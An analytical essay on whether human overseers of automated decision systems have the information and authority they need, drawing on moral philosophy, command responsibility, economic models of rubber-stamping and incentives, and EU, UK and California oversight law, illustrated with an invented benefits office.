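# Whether Human Overseers Have the Information and Authority They Need

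## What an overseer needs in order to oversee

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns one or more people to monitor an automated system and to intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Governments and companies use it when software helps decide who keeps a benefit, whom the police search at a border or whether a brain scan shows a bleed.

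Whether appointing an overseer helps depends on what that person knows and can do. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system.

An overseer, then, is a person or body whom someone has named to watch a system or organisation and step in when it goes wrong. A reviewer is an overseer who confirms or rejects a system's outputs one at a time. Neither is quite the same as a user. In the hospital example that Gaube and colleagues work through, the emergency clinician who reads a head scan with the help of an AI tool is using it, while the senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses is overseeing it. These are roles, and one radiologist can fill both. But using a system does not make anyone its overseer: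 Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, give the case of a patient talking to a mental-health chatbot. (Motahhare Eslami argued at the same seminar that users often find harms which formal audits miss. That may well be so, but finding a harm is only half of the job.)

The line between overseer and engineer is less clear. Langer and colleagues hold that training and good design make oversight possible but are not themselves oversight. But Gaube and colleagues count a developer as an overseer when the developer monitors the system's accuracy over many cases and retrains it if accuracy declines. The sensible test seems to be whether someone has assigned the engineer to watch for harm rather than to build the system.

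The numbers from here on come from an invented office that pays welfare benefits. Each day its software flags 600 claims for stopping payment, and 30 of those flags are wrong. Five reviewers, with six working hours each, must confirm or reject every flag. Rejecting a flag is an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the software produced. These details leave open whether the reviewers can see a claimant's file and whether payment continues after an override, but the organisation chart lists them as overseers either way.

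### Responsibility needs knowledge and control

It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what they could know about and affect. Most people readily accept this about a friend or a child, and the idea has a long history in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes two conditions that philosophers usually think are each necessary, and together sufficient, for praise or blame. The control condition is that the person acted freely. The epistemic, or knowledge, condition is that they were aware of what they were doing and what might come of it.

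In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. But if he never read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, or threw away the instruction booklet his employer gave him, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him.

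Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he threw the booklet away fully aware of what he was doing and what it might lead to. Since people rarely neglect things with that awareness, this view could excuse nearly everybody. Critics answer that a person could then escape blame simply by not thinking about the matter. For anyone assigning oversight jobs, the critics must be right, because otherwise the overseer safest from blame would be the one who never looked. This is why the principle includes what a person *could* know.

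The law of war similarly ties a commander's liability to his authority and knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can be guilty of a crime over atrocities he never ordered. *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, a 2021 briefing by the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out the elements. The accused must have had authority over the people who committed the crimes, known or had reason to know that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes. The briefing states that this is not strict liability (guilt regardless of fault), because the law requires only steps that the commander was able to take. But ignorance is not automatically a defense, because a superior who fails to keep himself informed can also be liable.

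International tribunals also look past rank and ask whether the superior had "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent and punish the troops' crimes. A person with no official position over the troops can have such control. The same distinction matters for overseers of every kind. Formal authority is the right on paper to overrule, stop or change something, while real authority is the ability to do so effectively in practice, without being punished for it.

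The hard cases depend on which of these the commander had. In the US Supreme Court's *United States, In re Yamashita* (1946), the accused had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they carried out massacres. The majority held that he had a duty to take the measures within his power, and let his conviction stand without weighing the evidence itself. Justice Murphy, dissenting, said that American forces had done everything they could to wreck the general's communications and his control over his men, and had then charged him with failing to control them. Appeal judges at the International Criminal Court later voted three to two to acquit Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes the majority's complaint that the trial judges had not appreciated the limits facing "a remote commander".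 Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* objects that the trial judges had already found that Bemba did control those forces, so the majority owed a better explanation. Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that a commander answers only for what lay within his power. They disagree about what was within it, a question of fact that is much easier to settle before a disaster than after it.

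### Four conditions for effective oversight

The fullest attempt to turn these ideas into a standard for overseers of AI comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person would need in order to do it. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

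- Causal power: the overseer can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". In plain terms, there is something they can do that averts the harm.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the courses of action open to them and follow through with it.
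- Fitting intentions: the overseer has intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

Causal power is the condition that organisations can most easily fake. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system. A stop button with a broken wire is one. So is the right to object in a workplace where everybody routinely ignores the overseer's objections, and this kind is worse because engineers can't find it by testing the button. In the example office, an override would be a pseudo-option if the software flagged the same claim again overnight and stopped the payment anyway. An option that works but is costly to use, such as halting a whole production line, is not a pseudo-option.

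Much of an overseer's self-control depends on the job rather than on character. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would normally wander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, can undermine both self-control and epistemic access. It becomes more likely as the machine gets more reliable, because it is then rational to focus on other things. In the example office, 570 of the 600 daily flags are right, which is accurate enough to make most people less vigilant.

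An overseer can have the wrong intentions without being malicious. For example, a personnel manager may have to hire the strongest candidates and also watch the hiring software for unfairness, and these duties will sometimes conflict.

Sterz and colleagues go further and claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together exactly what makes a person morally responsible, so effective oversight equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is partly true by construction, since they adapt a three-part definition of responsibility from earlier work and define effectiveness using the same parts. Read literally, the definition also excuses some negligence. A reviewer who never opened the guidance on her desk lacks epistemic access, so she would bear no responsibility for the errors she missed, though John would be held responsible despite not reading the warning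 sign. This can be fixed by holding her responsible for not opening the guidance, which she knew about and could have read.

The repaired equation implies that an organisation loses both the protection it wanted and the right to blame the reviewer if it withholds the file or disconnects the override.

The conditions are deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The conditions also don't guarantee a result, so a reviewer who meets all four can still miss a wrong flag.

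### Information and authority, together and apart

Of the four conditions, an organisation can most directly grant or withhold knowledge and power. This section calls them information and authority. Information means what the overseer learns about the system and the case early enough to use it. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who has both. She notices that an AI tool has reported something that is not on the scan, judges that the error could hurt the patient, overrides the tool and corrects the report. She can also report the pattern to colleagues who can suspend the tool.

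Technicians operating the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s, were free to stop a treatment, but apart from patients' reports of pain they had no way of knowing that they should. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how a technician who rapidly typed a certain wrong series of commands could make the machine release radiation while the display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technician would then deliver another. There were six known accidents involving massive overdoses.

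*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes the reverse case, in which an overseer has information but lacks authority. Border police search passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from booking records and social media data. An officer who can see that a match is mistaken may in theory let the traveller through. Wagner argues that in practice he has to carry out the search, partly because the police use every search, including fruitless ones, to test and tune the system. Yet the officer is personally liable for the search. Wagner's evidence that officers have to search in practice relies on conversations with people who know the field, so it is only suggestive.

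Elish uses the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of operators who had neither the information nor the authority they needed. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and none for a valve that a maintenance worker had left closed two days before. The operators inferred the water level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Elish says they also lacked the authority to put things right, but her own account doesn't fully support this, because they could switch off the emergency pumps, and did, which made the accident worse. They arguably lacked any say over the conditions they worked in. Managers had known for weeks that a filter was clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

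Real cases often fall into more than one category like this. Elish holds that the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, had enough information and that the design of the system disempowered them. But the pilots seem to have lacked information too. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Shortly before the crash, one of them said, "We don't understand anything."

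### Where the blame lands

After both accidents, the people at the controls were blamed. Elish calls a person in this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the human in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. American coverage of Flight 447 led with the pilots, and CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew about icing in the speed sensors and had begun to replace them. Elish objects that the "human" in "human error" almost never refers to the designers or managers, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

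Elish saw the same pattern in a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified the woman, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the system was driving. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was the person who might face a manslaughter charge.

Elish offers three or four famous accidents as illustrations of a concept, and so few cases cannot show how often the person nearest a failure is blamed for it. In the Therac-25 case, the manufacturer took the blame instead. Her explanation is that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. If she is right, the person nearest the failure is most likely to be blamed while the story is new and nobody yet understands the machine.

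Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* examines everyday working arrangements that produce the same predicament. In what he calls "quasi-automation", the system makes the decision and a human approves it without an examination that could have led to a rejection. One reason to include such a human is that certain legal safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions. Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation, including too little time, poor qualifications, missing information and liability itself. The more liability a person bears for the system's failures, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to bear it.

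Wagner also says that a reviewer with real agency should regularly change the system's decisions, and that one who very rarely disagrees with it probably has too little agency. This sign would identify many reviewers who simply approve whatever the system decides, but its reliability depends on how often the system is wrong. In the example office, reviewers who made no mistakes would still confirm nineteen of every twenty flags.

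## Why a reviewer without information or power approves

Suppose one of the five reviewers in the example office confirms all 120 flags she receives in a day without really examining any. This is rubber-stamping, the human part of Wagner's quasi-automation. Sometimes the cause is laziness or inattention, as most people would assume. But a conscientious reviewer might do the same if the job gave her nothing to examine, or if rejecting a flag would make things harder for her or achieve nothing.

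### The override rule

For any one flag, let q be the chance that the software is wrong. If the reviewer rejects a wrong flag, she spares the claimant a harm, H. If she rejects a correct flag, she does a harm, G, because the office goes on paying somebody who isn't entitled to the money. Either way she bears a personal cost, c, which might be extra paperwork, an annoyed manager or, in some workplaces, a formal penalty. She should reject the flag when

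q·H > (1 − q)·G + c

The left side is the harm she can expect to avoid, and the right side is the harm she can expect to do plus her own cost. Solving for q gives the threshold:

q > (G + c) / (H + G)

Doctors have a version of this rule without the c. As *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) describes it, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the treatment's benefits and harms. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is only 10%.

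In the example office, let H and G both equal 1 and let c be zero for now, so the threshold is 50%. A reviewer who sees only the flag knows that 30 flags in 600 are wrong, so for her q is 5%, which is below the threshold. She approves every flag because nothing she can see distinguishes one from another. This leaves 30 people a day wrongly without their payments, but rejecting everything would produce 570 wrong overrides. If she rejected a few flags at random to look diligent, she would be wrong 95% of the time.

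If a wrongful stop did more than nineteen times the harm of a wrongful payment, the threshold would fall below 5% and she should reject every flag, which amounts to switching the software off. Either way, she does not judge individual claims. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the general point that someone who must choose between a human's recommendation and an AI's, without knowing anything about the particular case, does best by always following whichever is better on average. Combining the two can improve on that only if the person choosing has information that differs from case to case.

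Suppose the reviewer now has the claimant's file, and it contains a kind of letter that is 20 times more likely to appear when the flag is wrong than when it is right. Before she read the letter, the odds that the flag was wrong were 30 to 570, or 1 to 19. The letter multiplies those odds by 20, to 20 to 19, so q is 20/39, or about 51%. She rejects the flag, but only just, because even evidence this strong barely justifies overriding a system that is right 95% of the time.

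The reviewer should also give the letter less weight if the benefits software has already taken it into account. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators found that professional radiologists with an AI diagnostic tool did about as well on average as those without it, though the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the radiologists gave the tool too little weight and also didn't account for the fact that they and the tool were often looking at the same information.

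Suppose next that the reviewer minds each override a fifth as much as she minds a wrongful stop, which is a moderate degree of self-interest. This personal penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold to 1.2/2, or 60%, so at 51% she approves again. To override, she would now need evidence almost 29 times likelier if the flag is wrong than if it is right. If her personal penalty is as large as H, the threshold reaches 100%, so she approves even when she is certain that the software has made a mistake.

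The rule so far assumes that every override takes effect. If only a fraction r do, the expected good and harm from an override are multiplied by r, but the reviewer still bears the full cost c each time. The threshold becomes (G + c/r)/(H + G). With a cost of 0.2, it is 70% if half of her overrides take effect and 100% if only one in five does. A cost she would normally ignore therefore becomes decisive when she expects the office to undo most of her overrides.

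### Why uninformed superiors follow their subordinates

Economists had already noticed that bosses often approve what they have the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this with a model in which a superior and a subordinate must pick one project or none. There are at least three projects, and they look alike until someone investigates. For each party, at least one project is so bad that neither wants to pick one without knowing which is which.

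The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Each chooses how much effort to put into investigating, and more effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth. That chance is E for her and e for him. He then makes a recommendation, and she decides.

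If the reviewer has learned which option she prefers, she picks it whatever the proposer recommends. If she has learned nothing and he has a proposal, accepting it is better for her than doing nothing or choosing without information. So she "optimally rubber-stamps" it, as Aghion and Tirole put it, which gives him the real authority over the decision even though she keeps all of her formal authority.

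She could investigate more, of course. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

so each small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)·B to her. That value shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy. If the example office's software always has a proposal (e = 1) and α is 0.95, finding out for herself is worth only a twentieth of B. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that one with an urgent decision makes a more cursory investigation. If α is high enough, she approves without checking at all. No one in the model is lazy or careless.

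The result depends on the basic model's assumption that the subordinate never proposes a project that is worse for the superior than no project. This assumption often fails in oversight. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would do the superior real harm, and the subordinate can prove which one it is, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out. Wrongly stopping somebody's benefits is surely a harm of this kind. So an uninformed reviewer can still use her formal authority to demand evidence if the office allows her to leave a flag undecided, which the example office does not.

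In the model, a supervisor's ignorance also has an advantage, because a subordinate who is unlikely to be overruled works harder to find good projects. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. This may be relevant to a board overseeing executives, but benefits software doesn't work harder when a reviewer is less likely to overrule it.

The reviewer might, though, because she has a boss of her own. In the model, the more likely a superior is to overrule his subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from investigating. Likewise, a reviewer whose manager reverses most of her overrides has less reason to open the file, so taking away her authority can also leave her without the information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reaches a related conclusion. In its model,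 an employer who wants a person to put effort into understanding a decision becomes more likely to let that person make it, and less inclined to invest in a reliable AI.

### What it costs to motivate careful checking

A reviewer could often find out whether a flag is wrong, but doing so takes effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), study what an employer must pay to make that effort worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding that keeping people vigilant costs more as an AI's failures become rarer.

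Suppose a careful check always reveals a wrong flag and takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents. The office can't see how hard she is working, so it pays a bonus for each correctly decided claim. If she confirms everything without reading it, she still collects the bonus on 95% of claims. Checking raises this to 100%, which adds an average of 5% of the bonus per claim. For that to cover her 50 cents of effort, the bonus must be at least $10 a claim, or $6,000 a day for 600 claims.

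Then engineers improve the software until only three flags a day are wrong. Checking now raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by half a percentage point, so the bonus must be $100, and the office pays $60,000 a day to catch three errors.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Verifying only a random sample of answers doesn't avoid this. For more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that depends on the accuracy of a whole batch, they prove a weaker lower bound that rises with the logarithm of 1/p. For a worker indifferent to risk, that bound less than doubles when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, though it grows without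 limit as the error rate approaches zero.

The underlying problem is that the office pays for correct outcomes, nearly all of which the software would have produced unaided. The office could instead pay only for errors caught. In the example, it would need to offer $10 per error if there were 30 a day, or $100 if there were three, for a daily total of $300 either way. But it would have to establish which overrides were right, and with only three errors a day, five reviewers would be competing for three payments.

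Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to a reviewer's work. If one claim in twenty contains a seeded error and catching it earns $10, checking is worth the reviewer's effort no matter how good the software gets, and the bonuses again come to at most $300 a day. This solves the problem in theory, but their experiments assume how workers respond to the bonus, so they can't show whether real reviewers would learn to spot the seeded errors.

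According to Wharton's summary, employers who don't solve the problem may delay adopting better AI, let it run alone and accept some failures, or deliberately choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. There is some evidence that less reliable AI has this effect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. The Innovation Growth Lab entry on the experiment reports that recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately, while those with the worse AI spent more time and effort. Even so, I think an official would find it hard to justify to claimants that the office chose worse software to keep its staff attentive.

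People check an AI's answers more carefully when checking takes less effort or earns them more, at least in simple tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, and when the AI's route was drawn on the maze instead of written as a list of turns. When the route changed colour from the point where it crossed a wall, no one accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. However, few mistakes in a benefits file can be displayed as clearly as a path through a wall.

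### What the models leave out

A reviewer can follow the override rule perfectly and still go wrong if she misjudges the software. If she believes that 1% of flags are wrong, the letter that should have brought her to 51% brings her only to 17%, and she approves even if overriding would do her no personal harm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which people who overrate an AI reduce their effort so much that a more capable AI can make the combined result worse. Experience may not correct the misjudgment, because a reviewer who confirms a wrong flag may never find out. Qi and Wang cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine can fail to learn whether it is better than they are.

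Reviewers can also spend their effort on the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote code. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed them.

Emotion also affects these decisions. Djulbegovic and colleagues tested the medical threshold rule on 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, using invented patients. Fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. But a model that added intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone, even though participants had seen what the calculation recommended in the survey. A reviewer might similarly dread making one override that lets a fraudster keep his money more than approving many wrongful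 stops that nobody will trace to her.

Habit, fatigue and loyalty can also lead a reviewer to approve. Someone who has just confirmed 119 flags probably doesn't work out q afresh for the last one, and tiredness makes every check harder. She may also approve because she likes the colleagues who built the software. We could count all of this as part of c, but if c can include anything, it will fit whatever she does. Loyalty to claimants or to a profession can also lead people to check without a bonus, and to override even when doing so hurts them. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The bonus calculation can't establish that, because it assumes that people check only when it pays them.

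A reviewer who approves everything out of habit looks the same as one who approves everything because her job gives her no reason to do otherwise. An office can begin to tell which is the case by giving the reviewer the file, removing whatever discourages her from overriding, and making sure that her overrides take effect. If the job was the problem, she should start rejecting some of the wrong flags.

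## What the law requires a named overseer to have

Two bodies of law contain tests that an outsider could apply to the five reviewers in the example office. The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build risky systems and how organisations staff them. Data protection law focuses on the person a decision affects, and counts a human reviewer only if the reviewer has a real part in the decision. Both cover information, authority and competence in some form, but they cover time much less, and neither sets a minimum share of wrong flags that the reviewers must catch.

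### The EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing, border control and access to essential services such as welfare benefits. Some duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

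- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

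Items (a) and (c) concern information about the system. Under (a), reviewers in the example office would know that about 5% of flags are wrong and which kinds of claim the software handles badly. Under (c), they would know what a flag means, such as suspected fraud or just a missing form. But neither item mentions information about the case, so a reviewer could know all of this and still be unable to tell whether a particular claimant should lose her money. Such a reviewer does best to approve every flag. One could read "monitor" broadly enough to include opening the claimant's file, but only the deployer could supply that file, because the provider doesn't hold the office's files.

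Item (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. A training slide would arguably satisfy it, and people can be aware of a bias without resisting it.

The Act grants overseers authority mainly in Article 14(4)(d). The words "in any particular situation" seem to rule out letting reviewers override only some kinds of flag, and the right not to use the system at all would let a reviewer decide a claim without it. However, a provider can only build the override function. The provider has done what Article 14 requires even if the office's payment system doesn't apply the override or a manager gives the reviewer a worse evaluation for using it.

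Point (e) does not specify which of several overseers should control the stop button. An office could reasonably let reviewers override individual flags but allow only a manager to halt the software. A reviewer who notices the same mistake in thirty files would then need a quick way to reach that manager.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. A second person helps if she looks at the evidence independently. If both people see only the match and know that the system is usually right, they will both confirm it.

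In the European Commission's copy of the Act, the second paragraph of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This fills part of the gap that Article 14 leaves, because the deployer controls the files, the workload and the consequences of an override. But the Act doesn't define "necessary", and the next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. Neither paragraph mentions time. The best argument that the law requires it is that a reviewer without enough time lacks necessary support, and the example office would have to apply that argument to its average of three minutes per claim.

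Article 26 also gives deployers duties that depend on what their overseers notice. A deployer must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published that July, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that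 the amended text, consolidated on 27 July 2026, keeps the wording of Article 26(2).

The Omnibus weakened a more general duty on competence. Organisations that use any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) would still require the office to have competent people, but complying with the looser duty wouldn't prove that it had them.

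Technical standards should eventually make the Act's vague words more precise. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows a standard the Commission has formally listed is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards are late. The Commission cited the lack of standards for high-risk systems when it proposed the Omnibus in 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum names the delay as one reason for the postponement. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on separate guidance about human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It might help an office write better procedures, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

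### Data protection law

European data protection law has had a test for reviewers since 2018. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may make a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or comparably serious effect on someone. Stopping someone's benefits clearly has such an effect. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. European regulators treat the rule as a prohibition, so it applies even if the claimant never objects.

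An organisation without one of those exceptions can therefore avoid the rule only if its decisions are not "solely" automated. The European regulators' guidelines, adopted in 2017, require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Having someone click "confirm" is not enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's regulator, restated the guidelines in 2019 and added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

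The European guidelines are stricter than the AI Act in two ways. They require the reviewer to consider the relevant data, which for a benefits claim must include the claimant's file. They also require that she be able to change the decision, whereas Article 14 of the Act mentions only the system's output. If she rejects a flag and the payment stops anyway, she has changed the output but not the decision.

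Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's 2019 advice, which also addresses the personal risk of overriding a system. Most legal tests ignore this risk. Under that advice, reviewers should have the authority to override the system and be confident that no one will penalise them for doing so. They should also have a healthy scepticism and some idea of how often the system could be wrong. In terms of the override rule, the office should give its reviewers a realistic q and keep c near zero.

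The UK has since written the test into statute. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK also relaxed its rules on such decisions, so an organisation may now make significant decisions by machine, except in most cases that involve sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An organisation whose reviewers fail the test has not necessarily broken the law, but it must provide these safeguards to everyone affected.

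The regulator, then the ICO, published detailed draft guidance on the new law on 31 March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) describes criteria covering when the human is involved, their power to change the outcome, their training and their access to relevant data. The training must enable the reviewer to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy. The consultation closed in May, and a new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO in September. The guidance was still not final in mid-November, when the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the AI and automated-decision guidance as "forthcoming". For now the draft is good evidence of the regulator's view, though the final text may differ.

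California's privacy regulator has issued rules whose duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which the rules define as a business using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under that definition, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This is probably the easiest of the tests to apply because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what she has, so a reviewer who has the file and the authority still fails it if she never opens the file.

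| Legal test | Information | Authority | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | To override the output and to stop the system | "Necessary competence" and training | Not mentioned, though "necessary support" may include it |
| GDPR Article 22, with the European guidelines | All the relevant data | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | Not mentioned |
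| UK Article 22A, with the draft guidance | Relevant data | To alter the outcome | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Involvement must come before the decision takes effect |
| California's rules | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | Not mentioned |

These tests define competence differently. The UK draft and California's rules emphasise understanding the software, but a reviewer also needs to know benefits law to change a decision competently. One practical check is whether she could decide the claim correctly without the software.

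The European test may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation may fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). This is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties. If the proposal passes, more organisations will be able to do without a reviewer, but those that claim to have one will still need a way to check that claim.

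### How courts and regulators have applied the tests

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that human involvement in the decisions was more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated. In a parallel ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the law on automated decisions to software that scored drivers for their likelihood of fraud. The Uber ruling is more relevant here because Uber could point to actual employees but lost because it couldn't show what they had contributed.

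More recently, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. In a report carried by Euronext, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The two sides disagree about whether a human was involved in the permanent deactivations, a question that good records should settle.

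The EU's Court of Justice extended the law to systems further from the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the bureau could say it only supplied a number, the bank could say its own staff made the decision, and a person refused a loan might find no one answerable for the score.

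Under the ruling, a flag in the example office could count as the decision if reviewers follow it almost automatically, even if an outside company produces it. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that they do, because even perfect reviewers would confirm 95% of the flags. The ICO advised in 2019 that routine agreement may make a decision solely automated, and the sensible reading is that this happens when reviewers can't show that they assessed the cases. A checker therefore needs to know what the reviewers examined before they agreed.

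A study of recruitment by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) shows how people can examine some cases properly and others hardly at all. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about their use of automated hiring tools. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at a dashboard of scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications, and managers seemed unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates.

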